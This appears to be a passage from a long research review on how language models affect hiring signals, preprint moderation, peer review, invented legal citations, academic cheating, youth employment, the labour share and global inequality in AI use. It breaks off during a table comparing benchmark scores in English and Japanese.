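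The researchers had a language model score proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had understood the task, and gave double weight to the five about tailoring. A proposal got no marks for tailoring if it was almost a copy of another by the same person. The researchers measured effort by how long the applicant took to apply after opening the job post.

Before ChatGPT, people who spent longer on a proposal wrote better-tailored ones. Employers preferred those applicants, who were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By mid-2024 the figure had fallen to $15. That understates the change, because scores had also become more spread out, so one standard deviation covered more points. An extra point on the 18-point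 scale was worth about $9 before ChatGPT and $3 afterwards.

The platform added its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Among proposals written with it, those that took the least time tended to score highest, the reverse of the old pattern.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on who gets work by fitting a mathematical model to the market before ChatGPT and then simulating that market without proposals.

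| Outcome | Simulated change without proposals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | Up by less than 1% |
| Total gain | −1% |

The market as a whole loses little, although able workers lose a good deal. Employers get less able workers, but paying them less roughly makes up for it. Workers also save the time they used to spend on proposals.

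The 19% and 14% are model estimates, although people often quote them as observed changes. The actual shift was probably smaller, because proposals in the 2024 data had lost much, but not all, of their value. The model also estimates ability from workers' prices and effort rather than from a direct test of their coding, and it leaves out any improvement that using an LLM makes to the work itself.

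Other studies also find that language models make written applications less informative, but they differ on how much. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used data from Freelancer.com and found that the link between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 51% after the AI tool arrived. In experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, generative AI made evaluators only 4 to 9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones, according to Columbia Business School. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which LLMs improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters care little about. The loss to employers probably depends on what other information they have about applicants, and Freelancer.com provides very little. Workers'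 visible characteristics, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability.

When text is easier to write, people also have more of it to read. The average job in the Freelancer.com data drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and employers looked at a smaller share of them.

### More papers than moderators can read

arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, has run into the same problem. Writing a paper used to take so long that its volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few people who posted far more than everyone else. The archive received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. September's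 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

Since October 1, 2026, each person has been able to submit only two papers a month to the preprint server. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was about 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the cap, but it had no obvious effect. It is also easy to avoid because it applies only to the person who submits the paper, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. A group of five could therefore post ten papers a month by taking turns.

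AI also helps people do good research faster, so the doubling is not a count of bad papers. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science on record depend on how many hours volunteers can spare rather than on how much science people are doing. That is a fair description. Moderators have no easy way to tell a productive scientist from someone posting boilerplate, so the rule treats them alike. SocArXiv, a similar archive for social science, used an even cruder rule. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away most papers about AI, partly to reduce its moderators' workload (Cohen, 2026).

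Peer reviewers can use chatbots, just as authors can. Editors normally take a detailed review as a sign that an expert has read the paper. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that LLMs had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. Pangram Labs, which sells detection software, later estimated that about 21% of reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading AI conference, were wholly AI-written. AI researchers are probably among the heaviest users of chatbots, so the share may be lower in other fields. An AI-written review can make sensible points, but editors can no longer be sure that a detailed review gives them an expert's judgement.

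### Invented cases in court

In 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public database of court rulings that deal with material fabricated by AI. It held about 712 rulings at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 10, 2026, according to the legal data company Vaquill.

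American courts account for 1,492 of these. People representing themselves filed the material in 885 cases, and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

In many of these cases, the court only gave a warning. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Where a court ordered a payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reported that in one recent case a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

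The database also doesn't give a rate. Recorded fabrications are rare compared with the hundreds of thousands of cases that American federal courts receive each year, but the database includes only those that somebody noticed. The rise may partly reflect judges looking harder. Even specialist legal research tools that look up real documents before answering made things up 17 to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

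Some judges and arbitrators have relied on invented cases, even though these are easy to expose because they aren't in the records. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on false citations, according to Charlotin. The prosecutor may not appear before that court for six months. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award for relying on authorities that do not exist.

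Subtler mistakes in AI-written legal briefs are harder to find. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a test in which briefs by even the strongest models sometimes conceded a point that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped a good argument from an earlier filing. The cited cases are real, so looking them up doesn't reveal these mistakes, which hurt the client.

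### Grades, cheating and false accusations

When students outsource coursework, they lose practice, and their grades become less useful to anyone else who relies on them. In November 2026 England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE published research on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. According to *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026), the research found that "a significant proportion" of assessments are unsupervised and that students could complete many of them to a high standard with AI and little engagement. This finding doesn't measure how many students do so.

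Chatbots appear to have had little effect on grades at some universities. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compared courses whose work chatbots can do easily with courses whose work they cannot, and found only small effects on grades, which were not consistent across methods. Students' admission test scores also predicted their grades as well as before. That link should have weakened if chatbots were helping large numbers of weak students get top grades. Lecturers may have hidden some of the effect by marking more strictly. At an Israeli university, grades in courses suited to AI rose by 1 to 1.5 points out of 100, according to research cited in *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026). Each of these results comes from a single university, and grades have risen more at some others.

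Many universities turned to software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The best products have improved a great deal since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the leading commercial detector made almost no mistakes on longer passages.

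Even rare mistakes add up, though. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and a student hands in 40 during a degree. If errors are independent, the student has a 33% chance of at least one false accusation (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). But errors probably cluster among students with a certain writing style, such as those writing in a second language, so fewer students would be falsely accused but some would be accused several times.

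A wrongly accused student also has little evidence to dispute. In a plagiarism case, the university can produce the copied source, but Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism software, points out that an AI detector produces only a number. American universities have been turning away from detectors, according to AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026).

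### Does AI destroy institutions?

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, think the damage goes much deeper than lost signals. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Courts, universities and the press, they argue, depend on people who know their field, on decisions that others can question, and on working relationships. They say AI erodes expertise because people stop exercising it, produces decisions without the deliberation that should lead to them, and isolates people, who consult a machine instead of each other. They told Hendrix (2026) that this mostly happens when AI works as intended, not when someone misuses it.

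The evidence gives some support to the claim about expertise. The lawyers who filed invented cases knew how to look up a case, so they failed to use their expertise but had not yet lost it. Students who outsource their practice may never acquire expertise. The hiring studies suggest a different harm, that employers get worse at recognising ability even if just as many people have it.

Nobody properly checked the reasons in the Georgia order or the Quebec award before signing, but a higher court caught the problem in each case. An AI-written peer review may do more damage in this respect, because a scientist whose paper is rejected often has no one to appeal to.

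The evidence here does little to support the claim about isolation. Trials of chatbot use have found almost no average effect on loneliness, and teachers and students have more contact when a university replaces essays with oral exams. False accusations of cheating could well damage their relationship, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI destroys institutions' ability to adapt, but the evidence so far is against this. arXiv and SocArXiv rewrote their rules, and courts have begun to require lawyers to verify their citations. The new rules are crude and may not be enough, but they show that these institutions can still adapt. The case that AI seriously harms institutions is much stronger than the case that it destroys them.

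### What could replace the lost signals?

Employers can interview people, universities can hold oral or supervised exams, and both can set a short task and watch someone do it. All of these are still harder for weak candidates than for strong ones, so they can still signal ability. They also take up assessors' time.

If an employer on Freelancer.com interviewed ten applicants for 20 minutes each, at $30 an hour, the interviews would cost $100, almost as much as the average winning bid of about $108. For a permanent job, $100 would be trivial. Interviews can therefore replace letters much more easily for well-paid posts than for small jobs.

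Universities face a similar calculation. Two examiners questioning each of 200 students for 20 minutes would need 133 hours of staff time in total, while one person spending 20 minutes marking each student's essay would need 67. Four invigilators can supervise all 200 students in a three-hour written exam, which takes 12 hours of staff time plus marking. Most universities will probably choose the written exam, even though it favours quick writers and cannot replace a long project. Either way, staff do the extra work, or students and taxpayers pay for the university to hire more of them.

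Some of the old signals are little loss. Alvero and colleagues (2021) analysed essays from 60,000 applicants to the University of California and found that the essays' content was more strongly correlated with family income than admission test scores were. A chatbot gives a poorer applicant some of the help that a richer one gets from a parent or a paid coach. On Freelancer.com, however, employers paid for tailored letters and not measurably for polished English, so tailoring may have been a fairer signal than most. Its replacement could be worse. Cui and colleagues found that employers relied more on past reviews once letters became less informative, which puts anyone looking for a first job there at a disadvantage.

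LLMs can help with the checking too. At ICLR's 2025 meeting, organisers randomly chose reviews to receive AI feedback, for example on vague comments, and 27% of the reviewers who got it revised their reviews. The Free Law Project, which published the article by Hicks, offers a free service that checks citations in a brief against more than 18 million in its records. Chatbots also explain the law to people who cannot afford a lawyer. Charlotin's database includes the 885 American cases in which people representing themselves relied on invented material, but nobody keeps a similar record of the people chatbots helped, for example by explaining an eviction notice in time for them to contest it.

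Another remedy is to charge a submission fee. This would at least put some of the burden on the people who create it, whereas at present an author saves weeks and a volunteer moderator gets another paper to deal with. But a fee is a poor signal of quality because everyone pays the same. In the example of the 20 applicants, a $20 fee on top of the $1 letter would cut applications to 14, since a fifteenth applicant's chance of getting the job would be worth less than $21. The employer would have less to read, but about half of the letters would still come from weak applicants. People who could not spare $20 would drop out first, whatever their ability.

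## Do language models widen gaps in pay and employment?

Once anyone can write a good cover letter, beginners find it harder to prove that they deserve a first job. LLMs also affect pay and employment more directly, and these effects can offset each other. A chatbot can help weaker workers catch up with stronger colleagues. It can also let a company manage with fewer workers, especially beginners. If it cuts the company's costs by more than the company cuts its prices, the owners get a larger share of the income.

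All of these effects can occur in one company. The table shows an invented call-centre company with revenue of $500,000 a year, before and after it starts spending $10,000 a year on a chatbot. Beginners become more productive, so the company pays them more, but it needs only three instead of five.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced agents | 5 earning $50,000 | 5 earning $50,000 |
| Beginners | 5 earning $30,000 | 3 earning $36,000 |
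| People who would have been beginners there | None | 2 earning $20,000 elsewhere |
| Owner's profit | $100,000 | $132,000 |

The pay gap between experienced agents and beginners has shrunk from $20,000 to $14,000, so a researcher who studied only the remaining agents would conclude that AI reduces inequality. But the owner used to earn 3.3 times as much as the lowest-paid of these 11 people and now earns 6.6 times as much. Wages have also fallen from 80% of the company's revenue to 72%.

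If a chatbot lets each agent handle 15% more calls, the company needs 13% fewer agents to handle the same number of calls. But if the company cuts its prices and gets 15% more calls as a result, it needs as many agents as before, and if calls rise further, it would hire more.

### Do weaker workers gain most?

The best-known evidence comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who worked for a company selling business software. An LLM suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers. The company gave agents the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. They reported in a 2023 working paper that agents with the tool resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the best agents hardly gained. In the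 version published in 2025, the average gain was 15%.

If a novice used to resolve two problems an hour and an expert three, a 34% gain takes the novice to about 2.7 and closes two-thirds of the gap. The tool had learned from the company's records which replies worked, so it passed the best agents' habits on to beginners. The best agents had little to learn from it because it was largely imitating them.

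Noy and Zhang found a similar pattern in a trial published in 2023. They asked 453 professionals to do short writing tasks, such as press releases, and gave half of them, chosen at random, access to ChatGPT. People with access took about 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% better. The weaker writers improved most. However, most of those who used ChatGPT said they had handed in its text with little or no editing. Their scores therefore converged partly because the same program had done the writing, and an employer has little reason to pay a good writer extra for text that ChatGPT wrote.

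Later trials in real workplaces partly confirm these results. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials of 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks (margin of error about 6 to 46%). Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more. The research organisation METR found in 2025 that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI on software they knew well. That result fits the idea that experts gain least, but the tools dated from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much current tools help or slow experts.

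Dillon and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned access to Microsoft Copilot among 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. Those who used it spent about two hours less a week on email, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of work they did. A time saving of that kind is unlikely to change how pay is distributed.

### When stronger businesses gain and weaker ones lose

The clearest contrary result comes from Kenya, where Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. Over about five months, the adviser made no difference to average sales and profits. But owners whose businesses were doing well at the start gained about 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, and those whose businesses were doing badly lost about 8 to 10%.

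Both groups asked for advice, but an early version of the paper suggested that the struggling owners did worse because they brought the adviser much harder problems. A support agent can send a suggested reply and see at once whether the customer is satisfied, but a shopkeeper who asks how to save a failing shop may get generic advice, such as cutting prices, and has to judge whether it suits the business. Good judgement then becomes more valuable. The pattern was milder among the American students in the trial by Contractor and Reyes, where those with better grades tended to gain more from AI.

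LLMs seem to narrow gaps when the task is well defined and the model's answer is good enough to use directly, but they can widen gaps when users have to decide which problem to work on and which advice to ignore. Most of the evidence for narrowing comes from tasks that a company or researcher had already chosen.

### More output but the same pay

Weaker workers who catch up in output may not catch up in pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. The occupations, which include software development, customer support and teaching, are among those LLMs can help most. Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed.

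Using difference-in-differences, the researchers found no effect of chatbots on pay or hours up to December 2024, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users said they spent the saved time on other work tasks, and 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Chatbot users who changed occupation did see their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give newcomers to an occupation access to expertise they lack. But people often change occupation for better pay, whether or not they use a chatbot. To attribute the faster growth to chatbots, the researchers would have to compare these users with non-users who also changed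 occupation.

### Fewer jobs for beginners in the United States

Studies of people who already have a job cannot show what happens to those who never get one. The most influential evidence on beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026 using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The paper sorted occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI, meaning how far an LLM could take over or speed up their tasks.

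Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, so the records show no sign of mass unemployment caused by AI.

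Employers hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations but did not lose them faster than elsewhere. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office work.

The link to AI is strongest where people use it to replace work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with the chatbot Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Youth employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in the measure of handing tasks over. It did not fall significantly with the measure of collaborative use, which went with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

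### Interest rates and earlier over-hiring

A general hiring freeze could look like an effect of AI, because American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and companies can save money by not hiring, without dismissing anyone. This hurts people looking for a first job most. It could also hurt occupations exposed to AI more than others, because many of them require a degree and so draw a larger share of their new workers from people aged 22 or older.

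Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
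| Working from home | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates does not change the estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. The researchers also found a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree. But their measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, such as construction, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies or banks.

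Adjusting for education makes a much larger difference, halving the gap. With all the adjustments together, the remaining 8 points are no longer statistically significant. This is hard to interpret because LLMs are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and lectures. If AI reduces demand for new graduates for that reason, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. If the pandemic instead left new graduates less well prepared, the adjustment is right. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

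Over-hiring could explain only part of the decline in youth employment. In the most exposed occupations, youth employment rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. A return to normal cannot explain the other 17, which took relative employment below its 2018–19 level. Excluding technology companies, where complaints about over-hiring were loudest, also barely changes the results.

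A more serious problem is that ADP's customers may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data. It was only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that smaller gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and disagree mainly about education, health and public administration. ADP's customers also tend to be large, so if young people are finding similar work at small new companies instead, the payroll data would show a loss of jobs that has not occurred nationally.

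### Why the Danish study reaches a different conclusion

Denmark has also seen a fall in jobs for young workers in several exposed occupations, but the cause is disputed. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers in the same occupations at workplaces that encourage chatbot use and workplaces that do not. The share of young workers changed by about the same amount in both.

They also calculated the most that chatbots could have contributed to the fall in the share of young workers. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and the largest effect consistent with the data was a loss of a third of a percentage point in those workplaces. That would lower the overall share by 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), but the actual fall was about 0.6 points. By this calculation, employers' adoption of chatbots explains less than a quarter of the fall, and possibly none of it.

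The American study compares exposed occupations with other occupations, so its estimate of AI's effect may include the effects of anything else that hurt office work after 2022. The Danish study avoids that problem by comparing employers within an occupation, but it can miss harm that reaches all of them. An advertising agency that bans chatbots may still lose clients who now write their own adverts with ChatGPT. Another agency may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year. Both would count as workplaces that do not encourage chatbots, and if they shrank as much as those that do, the comparison would show no effect.

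Humlum and Vestergaard use an economic model to argue that such spillovers should be small when the adopters themselves have not changed. They also report that 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. But everyone surveyed had a job in one of the 11 occupations, so the survey excluded people who had not been hired. The researchers accept that if employers cut hiring in anticipation of AI, this would push their estimate towards zero.

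The Danish records also end in December 2024, before companies had much experience with AI that carries out whole tasks by itself. This makes the Danish result weak evidence about 2026, but it cannot fully explain the disagreement, since the American payroll data already showed a gap by then. The most useful next step would be to extend the Danish comparison to the present. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot make the same comparison with their data, because ADP hides employers' names and nobody can tell which ones use AI.

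LLMs have probably cut hiring of beginners in some American office jobs, since the losses are concentrated where people use AI to replace work and have outlasted the rise in interest rates. The 19% figure is too uncertain to treat as the size of that effect, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe it as an early indicator rather than a causal estimate. Even a smaller effect would matter for inequality, because beginners who are not hired lose pay now and miss out on the experience that still seems to protect older workers.

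### Call centres

Call centres should show the effects of LLMs early, because answering customers' questions is close to what chatbots do. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimates that call-centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Revelio tracks workers largely through their online professional profiles. In its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

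The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. Better jobs are available, but few call-centre workers get them. Of those who move, 10.8% go into technical support, software and similar work, where typical pay is 7 to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

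By contrast, contact centres and related businesses in the Philippines, one of the world's main hubs for this work, added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The figure comes from the industry's association, which presented it as evidence that AI was helping the sector (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026).

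Both sets of figures could be right. Revelio counts call-centre workers around the world up to 2026, while the Philippine total covers one country in 2025 and includes other outsourced office work. A country can also gain jobs in a shrinking industry if companies move work there. LLMs may encourage this. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. If so, some of the new jobs in Manila would be ones that people in richer countries had lost.

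AI may have cost jobs in the Philippines even though the industry there has grown, because it might have grown faster without AI. The wider outsourcing industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. But The Straits Times points out that the old target required growth of 9.6% a year, compared with the 3.7% achieved in 2025, so it may have been too ambitious. Proposed American restrictions on moving call-centre work abroad could also be discouraging new contracts.

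Revelio's figures could instead overstate the effect of chatbots. Call-centre employment started falling about a year after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that chatbots may have contributed, but self-service apps and ordinary cost-cutting also reduce the number of calls that people answer. A study comparing companies that introduced chatbots early with those that did so late would be better evidence than either total.

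### The American labour share

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits. In the United States it fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half.

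A fall in the labour share usually widens inequality because wealth is distributed much less equally than pay. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the stock held by households. When income shifts from wages to profits, most workers therefore get very little of it back.

Another official measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, puts the labour share at 52.8% in that quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. The three-point gap between the two percentages exists because they measure different things, not because the labour share fell that much in one quarter.

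The decline began long before ChatGPT. By the Bureau's measure, workers' share was between 60 and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in January that the share had averaged 55.6% so far this decade. Even if LLMs had caused the whole drop from that average to 52.8%, they would account for 2.8 points of a total fall of at least 7.

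They probably caused less than that. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker trade unions and the movement of well-paid manufacturing jobs abroad, and more recently to automation and potentially AI. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the latest fall at least partly to companies' adoption of AI. But Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind record profits largely predate the AI boom. In the second quarter, output grew by 1.7% while hours worked rose by only 0.3%, and workers' pay barely kept up with prices.

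None of these accounts separates LLMs from other causes. The direct studies of workers suggest that LLMs have played a modest role so far. American payrolls have kept growing overall, and base pay in exposed occupations has moved much like pay elsewhere. But LLMs could lower the labour share without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut. If the Danish chatbot users do produce more for the same pay, the benefit goes to their employers or customers.

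Spending on AI can also lower the measured labour share. Gross domestic income includes the cost of replacing equipment as it wears out, and the chips in data centres lose their value within a few years. If workers receive 50, owners make a profit of 40 and replacing equipment costs 10, the labour share is 50%. If the replacement cost rises to 12 and nothing else changes, the share falls to 49% (50 divided by 102), though workers are no poorer and owners no richer. This may explain some of the recent fall. Researchers could check by subtracting replacement costs from income before calculating the share.

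AI could still concentrate profits in fewer companies. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies can do it. Capraro, Lentsch and colleagues (2024) warn in *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* that companies with more data can use that advantage to weaken price competition. So far the largest profits have gone to suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia, while OpenAI has spent more than it has earned. Much of the gain will reach customers as low prices if chatbot companies keep competing fiercely, but companies will be able to keep more of it if a few of them come to dominate.

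Economists could estimate how much LLMs contribute to the fall in the labour share by using difference-in-differences to compare industries that use LLMs heavily with industries that hardly use them. The national labour share alone cannot show how much of the fall is due to LLMs.

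## Which groups and countries gain, and which fall behind?

Fewer than one in five working-age people in the world use generative AI, so studies of pay in offices that have it miss much of the inequality. Some people have no access to a chatbot. Others have a worse one, because they cannot pay for the best models or because they speak a language that models handle badly. People with the same chatbot also differ in how skilfully they use it and in how much the same use helps them.

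Closing the gap in access to chatbots can widen the gap in exam scores. Suppose a chatbot raises scores by 10 points for pupils from richer homes, where a parent makes sure they still do the work, and by 2 points for pupils from poorer homes. If 60% of richer pupils and 20% of poorer pupils have it, their average scores rise by 6 points and 0.4 points, so the gap grows by 5.6 points. If the government gives the chatbot to everyone, the average gains are 10 and 2 points, and the gap is 8 points wider than it was before anyone had the chatbot. Poorer pupils score higher than they did before, but they are further behind richer pupils. If the chatbot instead lowers scores, the pupils without it are better off.

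### Use by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It compares the Global North with the Global South, roughly the rich countries and the rest. The latest figures in the table come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition of Microsoft's report.

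| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and the gap has widened in percentage points. But use has grown by about a quarter in both groups of countries since the first half of 2025, so the ratio between them has hardly changed. Poorer countries started from a lower level and have not caught up.

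Internet access may explain about half of the gap. Microsoft cites data from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, showing that 90.1% of people in the Global North are online, compared with 65.7% in the Global South. In the first quarter of 2026, 15.4% of people in the South used AI, or about 23% of those online. If the South had the North's level of internet access and the share of online people using AI stayed the same, about 21% of its population would use AI, and the gap would fall from 12.1 percentage points to 6.4. But newly connected people would probably be poorer than those already online and might use AI less. Basic digital skills are also less common in the South (48.2%) than in the North (70.1%).

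AI use varies widely even among rich countries, so income alone does not explain it. In the same quarter, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 63.4% in Singapore used AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States and 31.1% in Germany.

These estimates are weakest where people mostly use phones. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) scales up data sent back by the company's own software, using estimates of how many people have desktop computers and how much people in each country use phones instead. It also adjusts for internet access, so part of the link between internet access and AI use comes from the method. The estimates count someone who tried a chatbot once in the period the same as someone who used it every day.

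Anthropic found much larger differences in the use of its chatbot, Claude. In its September 2025 report, Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its working-age population would imply, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Use per working-age person was therefore 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Anthropic also found that 1% higher income per person went with 0.7% more use per person, so a country twice as rich would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person.

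Claude is only one product, and Nigerians may prefer others. But the difference between the two sources also suggests that counting users understates the divide, because users in rich countries may also use AI more heavily. Anthropic (2026) has since added measures of how complex people's tasks are and how often Claude succeeds at them. Claude produces these measures by reading anonymised conversations, which will seldom reveal what the user earns.

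### Income, education and gender

Within a country, gaps in access can be small once people are online. About 80% of secondary students used AI in the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied, where annual output per person is below $6,000. Students from families earning 5,000 to 10,000 yuan a month were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI than those from families earning under 200 yuan. Those from the richest families, earning over 30,000 yuan, were only 7 points more likely to use it than the lowest-income group. The county's income records look unreliable, but the gap by parents' jobs was also small. Students whose parents did knowledge-intensive work were 4 points more likely to use AI.

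The county survey probably makes access look more equal than it is. It went out online and missed about a tenth of the students, mainly those in remote rural areas.

Boys were slightly more likely than girls to use AI (82% versus 80%). Strömberg and colleagues cite surveys that found similarly small differences in China and the United States but a clear male lead in Britain. They also cite research showing that younger, better-educated and better-paid adults tended to start using AI for work earlier, although these traits predicted adoption only roughly.

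### Paid models

ChatGPT had just over 100 million paying subscribers in early December 2026, or about one for every 12 weekly users, according to Faisal's report. Users who don't pay get less access to the best models. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is 4% of annual output per person in the Chinese county and 0.3% in a country with output of $80,000 per person.

It is hard to tell how much subscribers gain from the better models, because people who pay are probably keener and more skilled than people who do not. A trial could measure the gain by giving free subscriptions to a random half of a group of non-paying users. The gap between paying and non-paying users may matter less over time if free models keep improving and are good enough for most questions. It would persist for the hardest tasks and for products that carry out long jobs, which cost more to run.

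### How well do models work in other languages?

Researchers often test models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, or on its harder version, MMLU-Pro. Microsoft compiled results for the same questions in English and Japanese.

| Model and test | Correct in English | Correct in Japanese | Errors in Japanese for each error in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU | 70% | 50% | 1.7 |
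| GPT-4o, MMLU | 89% | 80% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 75% | 69% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 85% | 87% | 0.9 |

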